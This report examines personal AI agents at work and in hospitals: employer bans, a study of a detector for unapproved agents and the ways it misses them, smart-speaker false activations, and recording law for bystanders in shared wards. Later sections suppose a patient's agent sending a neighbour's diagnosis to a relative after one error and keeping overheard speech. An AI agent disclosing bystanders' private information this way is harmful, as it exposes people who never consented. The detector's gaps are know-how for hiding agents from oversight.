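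Instead of banning agents, employers could isolate them. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, would run such an agent only in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) on a separate network with strict limits on traffic in and out. He thought many people simply installed it on their laptops. An employer could give curious staff a spare machine set up this way, with no work accounts on it. Staff would learn what the agent can do at little risk, but they couldn't use it for the tasks that made it attractive, because those require access to their real inboxes.

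Meta can hardly have objected to personal agents in general, since it launched Muse about seven months after the bans.

### Finding agents on company computers

An employer has to know where the agents are to enforce a ban. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published a study of whether software can find unapproved agents on Windows computers. They argue that finding agents matters more than finding earlier kinds of shadow IT, because agents leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and connections to other services, and some of these are agents too.

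Their model of this process uses the number of unapproved tools in a company in month *t*, written X(t). Each month the company removes or abandons a share δ of them. A share φ of the tools are agents, each of which creates σ new tools a month, and each of the A(t) employees who use an unapproved agent adds another ρ. This gives:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

If σφ is larger than δ, the tools multiply faster than the company removes them, and the total grows exponentially even when no more employees start using agents. In the paper's illustration, σφ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5. If the company removes 5% of the tools a month, the existing tools alone make the total grow by 5% a month. If it removes 15%, the number levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee. These values are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. The model gives a reason to look for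 what agents leave behind, but it can't predict how much a hospital would find.

The study sorts agents into nine classes. Five are recognisable products: coding agents that run from the command line, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI extensions for ordinary editors, and browsers that act for the user. The sixth is programs that run a language model on the computer itself. The other three are toolkits for building agents, home-made agents, and supporting software such as the servers that supply agents with tools.

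An agent can leave six kinds of evidence on a computer: the program's name and signature, running processes, network connections, installation records, settings and history. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left all six on the test machine. A short home-made script left two: a connection to Anthropic's servers and a command window it controlled.

Behaviour alone does not identify such a script. A program that contacts a language model every few seconds and runs commands looks the same as one that contacts a software library instead. Canale and Soulis call the harmless program the agent's "behavioural twin". A detector that ignores which service a program contacts must flag both or neither. Their tool, Agent Detector, therefore looks for a program that is connected to a known AI service and also runs commands. It also checks settings and installation records, but doesn't read prompts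 or files.

The researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins and five ordinary programming jobs, such as downloading and building software. Each program had eight seconds to settle, then ran for 24 seconds while Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers repeated the full test five times and counted a program as detected if the tool flagged it in most runs.

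| Method | Agents detected, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| A script with a web connection and a command window | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a command window | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The last row makes Agent Detector look more reliable than it is. The tool found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and it found 11 of the 12 in a separate set of runs with administrator rights. The researchers had also corrected it after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74% to 100%. The comparison with the two behavioural rules is more reliable, since both rules flagged all three twins.

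Timing causes many of the misses. To recognise most AI services, the tool relies on a list of recently visited addresses kept by Windows. In the tests, an entry lasted at most five minutes, or one minute for OpenAI. In normal use the tool scans once an hour. If an agent opens a single connection and keeps it open all morning, the scan has at best about a one in twelve chance of falling within those five minutes. Anthropic publishes fixed addresses for its service, so the tool can recognise it without the list. Even so, when an agent repeatedly opened and closed its connection to Anthropic, only 15 of 40 scans at random moments found it.

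The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux system running on the Windows machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. By design it does not cover personal devices or agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud, and it ignores connections from ordinary browsers. It could find a coding agent on a hospital programmer's laptop, but it would not find the nurse's agent if she set it up on her own phone and it read her work mailbox from the vendor's cloud.

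### A notice, and the sentence removed from it

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the tool, explains the company's AI policy and asks the employee to tick a box. It doesn't block anything, but the window comes back after every scan until the agent is gone. By contrast, when Microsoft's tool discovers agents, users "are not notified or affected", according to Microsoft's guidance for administrators.

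An early version of the notice told employees that they remained responsible for anything an agent did on their computer. Canale and Soulis removed the sentence because it may misstate the law in some countries. In France, for example, an employee's liability to the employer is limited, and the employer is liable to third parties for what its employees do. If a French nurse's agent sent a patient's scan to a stranger, the hospital could not defend itself against the patient's claim by showing that the nurse had ticked a box accepting responsibility.

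Clinton seems to disagree, arguing that an employee who uses an agent with her own login is accountable for the outcome. The two positions are compatible if he means accountability within the company. An employer may be able to discipline the nurse for connecting the agent and still have to compensate the patient.

The tick is also weak evidence that anyone read the notice, because any program running under the employee's account, including the agent, can write the same log entry.

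The detector also reduces employees' privacy, because an hourly record of active agents gradually shows when each employee works with one. Under French law, a hospital or other employer can look for agents, but it must first tell employees about any device that collects personal information about them. An employer with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before it introduces a means of monitoring them.

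### Do bans drive agents out of sight?

The case for a ban is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent discloses a diagnosis. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot. A ban is also easy to understand. Canale and Soulis expect that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and often don't know a policy exists. If so, a clear ban would be enough to stop many of these users.

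Clinton argued in July 2026 that refusing to approve agents makes matters worse because it produces "shadow adoption, which has zero telemetry and generally no off switch". Telemetry is a record of the agent's actions that the employer can check. He accepts that approval without controls also leads to incidents, so he recommends approval with limits. The employer would run the agent through its own account, choose which systems it can reach and remove dangerous actions. For example, an agent that can draft emails but not send them can't email a patient's scan to anyone.

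Clinton offers no data for the claim about refusal, and his employer sells the approved agents he recommends. Canale and Soulis have no agent to sell and also say that blocking pushes people towards personal devices and web versions, but they didn't measure it either.

The evidence they cite does not show whether employees whose employers ban AI conceal their use more than others do. The Melbourne and KPMG survey shows that rule-breaking and concealment are common, but doesn't answer that question. Nor do surveys by companies that sell AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn found in 2024 that 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, which could be as true in permissive firms as in strict ones. IBM reported that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, but those organisations may have had weaker security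 generally.

Research from outside the AI industry is older or more theoretical. A review of 107 studies of shadow IT concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. This supports the worry about hidden use, but staff also hid tools from firms that had never banned them. In a 2026 model of how companies govern employees' own AI tools, prohibition leaves almost as much risk as the baseline policies it was compared with. That result follows from the model's assumptions about how people respond to a ban, which are themselves in dispute.

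A ban may reduce total harm even if some employees keep using agents secretly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees use agents openly and a ban leaves 30 who use them secretly. The ban does more harm than good only if a secret agent is more than 100 / 30 ≈ 3.3 times as dangerous as an open one. If 60 carry on secretly, the threshold falls to about 1.7. Clinton's argument depends on both the share who carry on and the extra danger being high, but nobody seems to have measured either.

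The share of staff who keep using their own tools after a ban probably depends on what else the employer offers. Howell and colleagues trace shadow IT to official systems that are cumbersome or missing, and Clinton blames slow approval for most of it. A nurse who has an approved tool for summarising her inbox has little reason to use another in secret. A ban is also more credible if the hospital can enforce it. The hospital can keep cloud agents out of staff mailboxes by allowing access only from enrolled devices, but it has to rely almost entirely on trust to keep agents off personal phones.

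A hospital group could test this by counting agents before and after a ban at some of its sites, and comparing the counts with those from sites where staff get an approved agent instead. Canale and Soulis propose a field study that could supply the counts by running their detector for a few weeks without showing notices. The employer would have to tell staff first, and anyone who wanted to hide an agent could move it to a personal phone, where the detector would not find it.

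## What did smart speakers show about people who never agreed to be heard?

An employee who brings an agent to work has at least signed a contract with the employer, but Mrs Hall, in the next bed, and the visitor beside her have agreed to nothing. Smart speakers put many people in this position during the last decade. A smart speaker is an internet-connected loudspeaker that its owner controls by talking to a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri, and its microphones also pick up everyone else in the room.

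### When a bystander's words leave the room

The microphone is always on, but at first only the device processes the sound. It listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Apple's *Hey Siri* explains how this works on an iPhone. The microphone takes 16,000 samples a second, and software turns them into slices of about a hundredth of a second. A neural network examines about twenty slices at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, and estimates how likely they are to contain parts of the phrase. In a later design, Apple added a second check of the phrase, a test of whether the phone's owner spoke it, and an analysis of whether the rest of the sentence was meant for Siri.

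When an Amazon Echo speaker detects the wake word, a blue light comes on and the device begins streaming sound to Amazon's servers. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the stream includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, so the device must hold the most recent sound in a short buffer. The servers then check for the wake word again with more computing power and end the stream if they don't find it, as Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains.

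A bystander's words therefore leave the room before Amazon's servers run the more reliable check. If a doctor says something that sounds like "Alexa" beside Mrs Hall's bed, part of the next sentence may reach Amazon before the servers detect the mistake. The recording can then appear in the account holder's history.

If the servers accept the wake word, they transcribe the speech and act on it. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, a 2026 audit of three voice assistants, found that Amazon keeps recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default. The account holder can have them deleted after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings. With the second option, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. People also review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions to improve the system.

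The Washington Times (2025) reported that owners of three Echo models could have their speech processed on the device instead of sending recordings to Amazon. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025 as it added generative AI to Alexa. Visitors never had that choice. A visitor may recognize what the blue light means, and she can press the button that cuts power to the microphones, but only the account holder can find and delete what the device has already sent.

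### Four failures

In May 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, got a call from one of the husband's employees in Seattle, who told them to unplug their Alexa devices. He had received a recording of them talking at home about hardwood floors. Amazon told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that the couple's Echo had mistaken a word for "Alexa" and the conversation that followed for a request to send a message. According to Amazon, the Echo then asked aloud "To whom?", matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked the couple to confirm the name and took something else they said for "right". The wife said she had heard no such questions. Even if the Echo did ask them, the safeguard was weak, because the device could mistake conversation for confirmation from people who didn't know they were being asked.

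In 2019, news reports revealed that workers and contractors listened to recordings from voice assistants. Good Morning America's *Alexa is always listening* relayed a Bloomberg report on Amazon workers who transcribed clips from Echo speakers. Most clips were dull, but two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. That July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. The Guardian then reported that contractors who graded Siri's responses had heard private conversations between doctors and patients. The people in those conversations may not have known that a device was recording them, let alone that a stranger would listen.

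The US government's case against Amazon concerned the deletion of Alexa voice data. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the privacy group EPIC (2023), and Amazon kept their voice recordings indefinitely. When parents asked Amazon to delete their children's data, it allegedly kept the transcripts, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (*Alexa, Delete My Child's Data*). Amazon settled, agreeing to an injunction and a $25 million civil penalty (Justice Department, *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*). The settlement bars Amazon from using voice data to create or improve products after a customer has told it to delete that data, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

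Apple paid $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that accidental Siri recordings broke wiretap laws, so no court decided whether they did. *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) limited claims to people in the United States who had owned or bought a device with Siri and whose private communications Apple had obtained through an unintended activation, so a guest who had never owned one got nothing. Owners got about $8 per device, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

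| Case | Control that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Portland family, 2018 | Confirmation before sending a message | Amazon offered to turn off messaging on the family's devices and looked for ways to make a repeat less likely |
| Human review, 2019 | Clear notice that people might listen | Google and Apple suspended the reviews and later asked users to opt in |
| Children's voice data, 2023 | Deletion on request | A $25 million penalty, deletion of inactive child accounts and a privacy programme |
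| Siri settlement, 2025 | Wake-word detection | $95 million for device owners, and deletion of recordings from before October 2019 |

These remedies mostly gave money or control to customers. When human review is opt-in, a patient whose conversation is recorded is protected only if the device's owner declines. A child who visits a friend has no Alexa profile for a parent to delete. In a hospital, a vendor can likewise improve its privacy settings considerably without giving Mrs Hall any way to use them.

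### How often do speakers wake by accident?

The most detailed measurement is now dated, since the devices are from 2019 or earlier. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played television shows to seven smart speakers running four voice assistants. The 134 hours of dialogue came from 12 series and contained more than a million words. The team played all of it twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where one of the speakers was not on sale.

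The speakers stood in a cabinet while a camera recorded when their lights came on. For each activation, the researchers searched the subtitles for the wake word within 20 seconds before or after. If it wasn't there, they counted the activation as false. They also monitored network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, checked the recordings listed in the user's account. These lists matched the camera's results in at least 96% of cases, so nearly every false activation on those devices put a recording on a company's server.

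The researchers found no evidence of constant recording. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, from an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" while the series *Riverdale* was playing. Across all the series, the worst devices averaged about 0.4 an hour, according to Dubois and colleagues' summary. Typical false activations lasted a few seconds, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to record a diagnosis. The much-repeated figure in CBS News' *Smart Speakers Can Accidentally Start Recording Up To 19 Times Per Day* comes from a preliminary analysis that the researchers later replaced.

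Some phrases that woke the devices are common on a hospital ward. "I'm sorry" woke the HomePod, and "I care about" woke an Echo listening for "Alexa". Staff could not rely on learning which phrases to avoid, because most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeats. Unclear or foreign speech seemed to cause more of them, and *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most per word. A patient who speaks little English or has a weak voice after an operation might therefore be recorded by mistake more often than other patients.

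The researchers tested the devices with television, not the sounds of a hospital ward, and the devices were newly reset and had not adapted to a household. The camera may also have missed some activations, so the researchers treat their counts as a minimum.

There seems to be no comparable test of current speakers, but newer studies show the problem persists. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, a month-long study in people's homes published in 2024, Alexa woke by mistake in 15 of 2,552 interactions. This is a share of recorded interactions, so it can't be compared with an hourly rate.

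In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav still call false activations "a persistent challenge". They built a filter that learns from users' reactions, such as saying "stop". At one setting, it caught 41% of unintentional activations, compared with 25% without the learning. The filter works only after the system has transcribed the speech, so it can stop an assistant from acting on Mrs Hall's words but not from capturing them.

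Assistants without a wake word can also pick up background speech. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The microphone opens when the user touches the screen or when the watch starts a conversation, for instance to remind the user to drink. The researchers classified 3,030 different inputs that the assistant had failed to understand, from more than 500 people over six months. About 71% were unintended, often fragments of background speech. Failed inputs made up only 6 to 7% of all requests. Still, when a watch asks a patient a question on a hospital ward, it may record someone in the next bed.

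### Working in someone else's smart home

These counts don't show how it feels to live or work near a device that another person controls. Domestic workers have longer experience of this than ward staff. He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026). The interviews averaged 74 minutes. All the workers had regularly encountered smart devices with AI functions in an employer's home and also used such devices in their own. The researchers asked where the devices were, what they recorded and who could see the data, then coded the interviews by theme.

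The workers complained most about cameras, which some employers had put in bedrooms. They also feared what software might infer from the recordings. For example, an employer could use a camera that detects crying to judge a nanny by how quickly she reached the baby. One worker said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself". Another turned her back to the camera for a moment of privacy. Some also saw benefits, since footage could settle a dispute in their favour.

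Smart speakers raised a different worry because they kept data about people who had left. One worker found traces of a previous employee in the household's speaker and asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" Some employers also told workers to check what the children had said to a speaker, so the workers had to monitor others while worrying about being monitored themselves.

Few people could easily refuse to be monitored. Migrant workers feared losing their jobs or visas, and contracts sometimes mentioned only "CCTV" when the cameras could also analyse sound. Asking sometimes helped. For example, one worker got an employer to move a camera out of the bedroom.

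He and colleagues recommend guest and bystander modes, which temporarily limit recording, turn off AI analysis or shorten the time a device keeps data. People who can't change the settings should still be able to see whether the device is recording, what it keeps and when someone changes the settings. The researchers suggest a sound when analysis begins and a display in the home that people can read without an app. An uncooperative owner should not be able to disable these signals. Workers should also be able to inspect and delete data about themselves, and the device should delete or anonymise that data when they leave the job.

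The researchers did not build or test any such mode. They relied on workers' accounts and did not interview employers or examine the devices. Their 18 interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, but they help explain why a light on the device is not enough. A worker who sees the light may know she is being recorded and still be unable to object.

A nurse is better placed than many of these workers, because the patient who controls the agent is not her employer. If she objects to being recorded, she can ask the hospital to support her. But she can't leave a patient untreated because a phone is recording, and she may speak more guardedly if she expects software to analyse every sentence. Mrs Hall is more like a live-in worker, since she sleeps in the room and may be too ill to leave.

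When the doctors on the ward move to the next bed, a bystander mode might pause the agent's microphone and show a light that Mrs Hall can see. It might also delete anything the agent had already recorded about her. The hospital would need a way to check that the mode was on, because the phone could be face down under a blanket.

### How far the comparison holds

The rate of false activations doesn't matter when a personal agent listens continuously. A speaker with 0.4 false activations an hour would record 4 seconds of unintended speech an hour, even if each activation lasted 10 seconds. An agent that listens throughout would record 3,600 seconds, or 900 times as much. A better wake-word detector wouldn't reduce this, because the patient has turned the microphone on deliberately.

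Agents also differ from smart speakers in what they do with speech. In the Portland case, the Echo had to misinterpret the conversation several times before it sent the recording. If the patient's agent has standing permission to update her brother, it could send him Mrs Hall's diagnosis after a single mistake. It may also retain what it heard on the ward round and use it when the patient returns months later to answer a question about her own treatment.

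Smart speakers are beginning to work more like agents. When a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, Amazon turns on a mode that accepts further requests without another wake word. Alexa+ can also remember things and draw on the user's calendar and email. However, these speakers still normally wait for a wake word to begin a conversation.

A speaker usually stays in the house, where a worker can at least point to it and ask the owner what it has stored, but the patient's agent goes home with her. Its notes on Mrs Hall may remain on the patient's phone, in her brother's messages and on the vendor's servers, and the hospital may not know which vendor to contact. Mrs Hall is even less likely to ask for them to be deleted, because she doesn't know they exist.

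An agent could protect bystanders better than a smart speaker in one respect, because a language model may be able to tell that the doctors have turned to another patient and leave that part out of its notes, whereas a wake-word detector only recognises sounds. But agents' results in privacy tests give little reason to rely on this. Pausing the microphone would be safer, and the patient is usually there to do it, while a speaker's owner may be out. A nurse can ask the patient to pause the agent before the doctors speak to Mrs Hall, but whether the hospital can insist depends partly on the law on recording.

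## May a patient's or visitor's assistant record the people around it?

A patient who lets her agent listen on a ward is subject to both the law on recording and the hospital's own policy. If she breaks the law, she could commit an offence or owe somebody damages. The hospital's policy can be stricter than the law, because a law that permits a recording doesn't generally oblige a hospital to allow it on its premises.

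### One-party and all-party consent

Under one-party consent, a recording is lawful if one person in the conversation agrees to it, and that person can be the one recording. Under all-party consent, everyone in the conversation must agree.

US federal law follows the one-party rule. Section 2511 of the Wiretap Act (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023) lets a private person record a conversation if she takes part in it or a participant has agreed beforehand. That permission doesn't cover recording to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). States can be stricter. Most require only one party's consent, according to STAT News' *After hospitals, patients get a turn to bring AI* (2026), but some, including California and Washington, require everyone's.

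When the doctors talk to the patient at her own bed, she is a party to the conversation. In a one-party state, she consents by switching the agent on and need not tell anyone. In California, she also needs the doctors' agreement. Under California's *Penal Code section 632*, recording a confidential conversation without it can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both. Consent is easier to obtain in Washington, where, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Washington Recording Law*, she need only announce the recording to the other parties in a reasonably effective way. She could say "my phone is taking notes" as the doctors arrive, as long as the recording includes the announcement.

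### The conversation behind the curtain

When the doctors move on to Mrs Hall, the patient whose assistant is recording is no longer a party to the conversation, so her consent no longer permits the recording. Even in a state that requires only one party's consent, someone in the new conversation has to agree to be recorded.

| Conversation | Who must agree under a one-party rule | Who must agree under an all-party rule |
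|---|---|---|
| The patient and her doctors | The patient alone is enough | The patient and all the staff taking part |
| Mrs Hall and her doctors | Mrs Hall or one of the doctors | Mrs Hall and all the staff taking part |
| Two doctors discussing Mrs Hall | Either doctor | Both doctors |

The second row leaves a gap. Suppose a doctor tells the patient, "Leave it on, I don't mind," and then goes to talk to Mrs Hall in the next bed. The patient could argue that the doctor, as a party to both conversations, had agreed to have both recorded. If a court accepted that, recording Mrs Hall would be lawful in a one-party state even though nobody had asked her. Staff who give permission should therefore limit it to the patient's own conversation.

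Mrs Hall's protection also depends on whether her conversation counts as private. The federal Act covers speech only if the speaker expects that nobody will intercept it and the circumstances justify that expectation. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, intercepting means acquiring a communication's contents through a device. Mrs Hall knows her neighbour can hear her, but she may still reasonably expect that no device is capturing her words.

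California's definition is less helpful to Mrs Hall because it excludes conversations when the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear *or* record them. The patient's lawyer would argue that she expected to be overheard because there was another bed two metres away. California could thus give her less protection than federal law does, even though its consent rule is stricter. Washington's courts consider several factors, including the place and the presence of third parties, so a shared room could count against her there too.

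One-party consent states also differ. CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) explains that New York makes eavesdropping a felony. But the state's offence of "mechanical overhearing" applies to someone who is not present at the conversation, so a court would have to decide whether a patient on the other side of a curtain is present. No reported decision seems to address an AI agent in a shared hospital room.

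The federal and Californian offences both require intent. A patient who switched the agent on for her own ward round and then fell asleep could argue she never meant to record Mrs Hall. That defence is weaker if she set the agent to listen all day, knowing there was a second bed. It would be stronger for the owner of a smart speaker that started recording by accident.

Passing the recording on can be a separate offence. Federal law forbids anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that a conversation was illegally intercepted from disclosing its contents. The agent's evening summary to the brother could be a second violation, and each violation carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would probably not pursue a convalescent patient. Civil claims are more plausible, since California allows $5,000 in damages per violation without proof of loss, and a vendor with many users is a more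 attractive defendant than a patient.

A sign on the ward might not establish consent to recording. The Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* says consent can be implied, for example when people know a bank has a surveillance camera. But the recordings it describes are made after notice, to protect an institution or a person, and capture no more than necessary. Recording to give a patient better notes hardly fits that description. Both statutes also exempt hearing aids, but an agent that keeps a transcript does more than correct the user's hearing.

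### Why HIPAA binds the hospital and not the phone

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the main US law on the privacy of medical information. It applies to covered entities (health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and most healthcare providers) and to their business associates, the companies that handle patient data for them. Neither the patient nor her agent's vendor falls into these categories, unless the vendor works for a covered entity. HHS, the US health department, explains that HIPAA therefore generally doesn't protect health information on a personal phone, wherever the information came from.

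A firm that runs a patient portal for a hospital is a business associate under HIPAA (HHS, 2016). HIPAA would likewise cover a bedside agent's recordings if the hospital supplied the agent. If the patient downloaded the same software herself, protection for the recordings would depend mostly on the vendor's terms of use, consumer-protection law and state privacy laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told STAT News that what happens to data on the patient's side "depends on these user agreements".

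An employee's agent differs from both because the hospital is responsible for how its workforce, including the nurse, handles patient information. If the nurse's personal agent sends a recorded conversation about Mrs Hall to a vendor that has no contract with the hospital, the hospital may have broken HIPAA even though it never chose the vendor.

HIPAA doesn't require hospitals to stop people nearby from overhearing conversations about a patient. HHS's *Incidental Uses and Disclosures* (2002) says that a doctor may discuss a patient's condition in a semi-private room and that hospitals need not provide private rooms or soundproof walls. The hospital must take reasonable precautions, such as lowered voices or curtains. An incidental disclosure is one that the hospital cannot reasonably prevent and is "limited in nature".

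The 2002 guidance does not deal with a neighbour's recording device. A complete transcript on a vendor's server is a less limited disclosure than a half-heard sentence. If the nurse can see that the phone is recording, the hospital can prevent the disclosure fairly easily by asking the patient to pause it. A regulator could therefore decide that reasonable precautions now include that request, though HHS doesn't appear to have said so.

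According to Inside Privacy's *HHS Clarifies HIPAA Liability for EHR System Developers*, HHS said in 2019 that when a patient asks a hospital to send her records to an independent app, the hospital is not liable under HIPAA for what the app does with them afterwards. This doesn't help with Mrs Hall's scan, because she never asked the hospital to give it to her neighbour's agent.

### The United Kingdom

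British law does not generally require consent to record a face-to-face conversation, so a patient who secretly records her own consultation normally commits no offence. Data protection law exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, which would usually cover notes she keeps for herself. If she posted the recording online, the exemption would no longer apply, and the people recorded could also sue for misuse of private information.

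Recording the patient in the next bed is riskier. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court judge in Oxford found that a man had breached data protection law with a doorbell camera and security cameras that could pick up his neighbour's conversations well beyond his property. The judge treated the microphones' long range as particularly serious. A county court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a home rather than a hospital. But it suggests that a person may be responsible for what her device picks up beyond her own part of the space. A British court would focus more on how much the agent collected, and why, than on how many people had consented.

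### What patients record and what hospitals allow

Patients were recording their doctors before they had AI agents. In a 2015 *BMJ Open* study by Elwyn, Barr and Grande, 15% of respondents to a UK online survey said they had secretly recorded a clinical encounter. Some wanted to listen again or share the recording with family, and others wanted proof after receiving poor care in the past. The sample was small and self-selected, so 15% may be too high for patients in general.

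In a US survey that Barr and colleagues published in 2018, 98 of 524 members of the public (18.7%) had recorded a visit, and 14 (2.7%) had done so without the clinician's permission, so about six in seven of those who recorded had asked the clinician or been offered a recording. The survey predates apps that turn a recording into a summary within minutes. It also asked only about patients' own visits, so it doesn't show how often patients record other patients nearby.

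STAT News reports that several apps for recording medical visits are now on sale, though they often have only thousands of downloads. The founder of one, VisitRecall, recorded a hospital visit after his son's concussion and sent his wife a summary before leaving the room. Hospitals may be unintentionally encouraging patients to record. More than a quarter of US medical practices use ambient scribes, which are AI tools that record a visit and draft the doctor's note. Karandeep Singh, chief AI officer at UCSD Health, said patients who sign a form letting the doctor record feel entitled to ask for the same.

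Hospital policies vary. Singh said some health systems forbid patients to record visits at all. Regan, Pyle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Behind clinic doors* that other institutions may lack official guidelines and that clinicians may not know their own state's law. Gerke suggested that hospitals may fear recordings could be used as evidence in malpractice claims. Hospitals also can't check the security of an app they didn't choose, and doctors worry that patients will get two conflicting accounts of one visit.

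Most app developers advise patients to ask first, even where the law doesn't require it. Several suggest asking to use a "note-taker" and avoiding the word "record". This may make doctors more willing to agree, but a doctor who imagines typed notes may not have consented to an audio file in a vendor's cloud. In a state that requires everyone's consent to a recording, that misunderstanding could matter legally.

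Kin Health's app shows patients only summaries and follow-up tasks, which its chief executive says reduces health systems' concerns. Advoca's founder considers access to the full transcript a safety feature, because a patient can check it when a summary looks wrong. Kin Health's design is safer for Mrs Hall as long as the vendor also deletes the audio, but access to the full transcript may be safer for the patient, who has to take the right antibiotic.

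### Cameras in care homes

The closest model for regulating a patient's recorder is the law on cameras in care homes. Several US states let residents install their own cameras, mainly so that families can detect abuse and neglect. Texas passed its law in 2001, and Illinois's Authorized Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities Act took effect in 2016, and both include rules for shared rooms.

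| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Roommate | Must consent in writing, can set conditions on sound and camera angle, and can withdraw | Must consent in writing, and can require that the camera points away or that sound is limited |
| Notices | Signs at the building's entrance and at the door of the room | Signs at the building's entrance and at the door of the room |
| Cost | The resident pays for everything except electricity | The resident pays for everything except electricity |
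| Facility's duties | Must not retaliate or tamper with the device, and must try to accommodate the resident if a roommate refuses | Must permit monitoring, provide a secure mounting place and power, and not refuse admission because of it |

Unlike ordinary consent laws, these laws give the resident a right to record, but the resident must tell the facility and get the roommate's agreement. In Illinois, if the roommate refuses, the facility can meet its duty by offering to move either resident to another available shared room. If it has no space, it must reconsider the request every two weeks. The resident may also choose a private room but has to pay for it. Illinois runs a small fund that helps some residents on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to buy a device.

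Illinois also limits what happens to the recordings. Staff can't view them without the resident's written consent, and people may share them only to address concerns about residents' health, safety or welfare. A daughter could show the authorities a video of a fall, but she couldn't post one of the roommate's bath online. An equivalent rule for agents would let the patient send a recording of rough treatment to a regulator but forbid the routine update that contained Mrs Hall's scan.

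The roommate's power to set conditions would work well in a hospital. Mrs Hall could allow the agent during her neighbour's ward round and require a pause during her own. The rest of the procedure is too slow, because the patient is in hospital for a week and would leave before the first two-week review. Mrs Hall may be sedated or confused, and another woman may have her bed by Thursday, so somebody would have to ask again at each change. Hospitals also need single rooms for infectious patients, so they can't easily use them to settle disagreements about phones.

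A phone also differs from a wall-mounted camera, which a sign at the door warns every visitor about. The phone moves around with the patient, and its recordings may go to a vendor. A hospital rule based on the Illinois Act would therefore also have to cover where the agent may listen and what its vendor keeps.

### The hospital's recording and the patient's

Hospitals and clinics already make their own recordings, while patients ask for permission to record. In March 2026, Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth visit with her doctor at the Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find Raphael a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. An ambient scribe called DAX recorded the visit. Raphael asked the clinic for the audio and sued for it when the clinic refused.

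Washington patients have a right to their recorded healthcare information, but a provider can withhold material compiled and used "solely" for certain purposes, including administrative ones. On 7 August the court ruled for the clinic in *Raphael v. Mantei*. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the judge took "administrative purpose" to mean the internal operation or use of an institution, and found that helping a doctor write up a visit qualified. The American Medical Association and two state associations, which supported the clinic, compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes that the doctor uses to produce the real record.

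The comparison is reasonable for the doctor's use of the recording but fits the patient's interest less well. The audio also contains what the doctor left out of handwritten notes. Raphael wanted a record of a conversation that ended her treatment, and a clinical summary may not include the doctor's wording.

The ruling has limited reach because it comes from a trial court, interprets one state's statute and concerns a telehealth visit. HIPAA separately gives patients a right of access to the "designated record set", broadly the records a provider uses to make decisions about them. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026) advises providers to decide whether scribe audio is part of that set. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* warns that a recording may become part of it by default if a busy doctor delays finishing the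 note. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that more such disputes may follow.

The ruling adds to an imbalance between the two recorders.

| | The hospital's scribe | The patient's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse it? | The patient | The doctor in an all-party state, and the hospital through its policy |
| Does HIPAA protect the recording? | Yes | Generally no |
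| Who decides how long to keep it? | The hospital and its supplier | The patient and her vendor |
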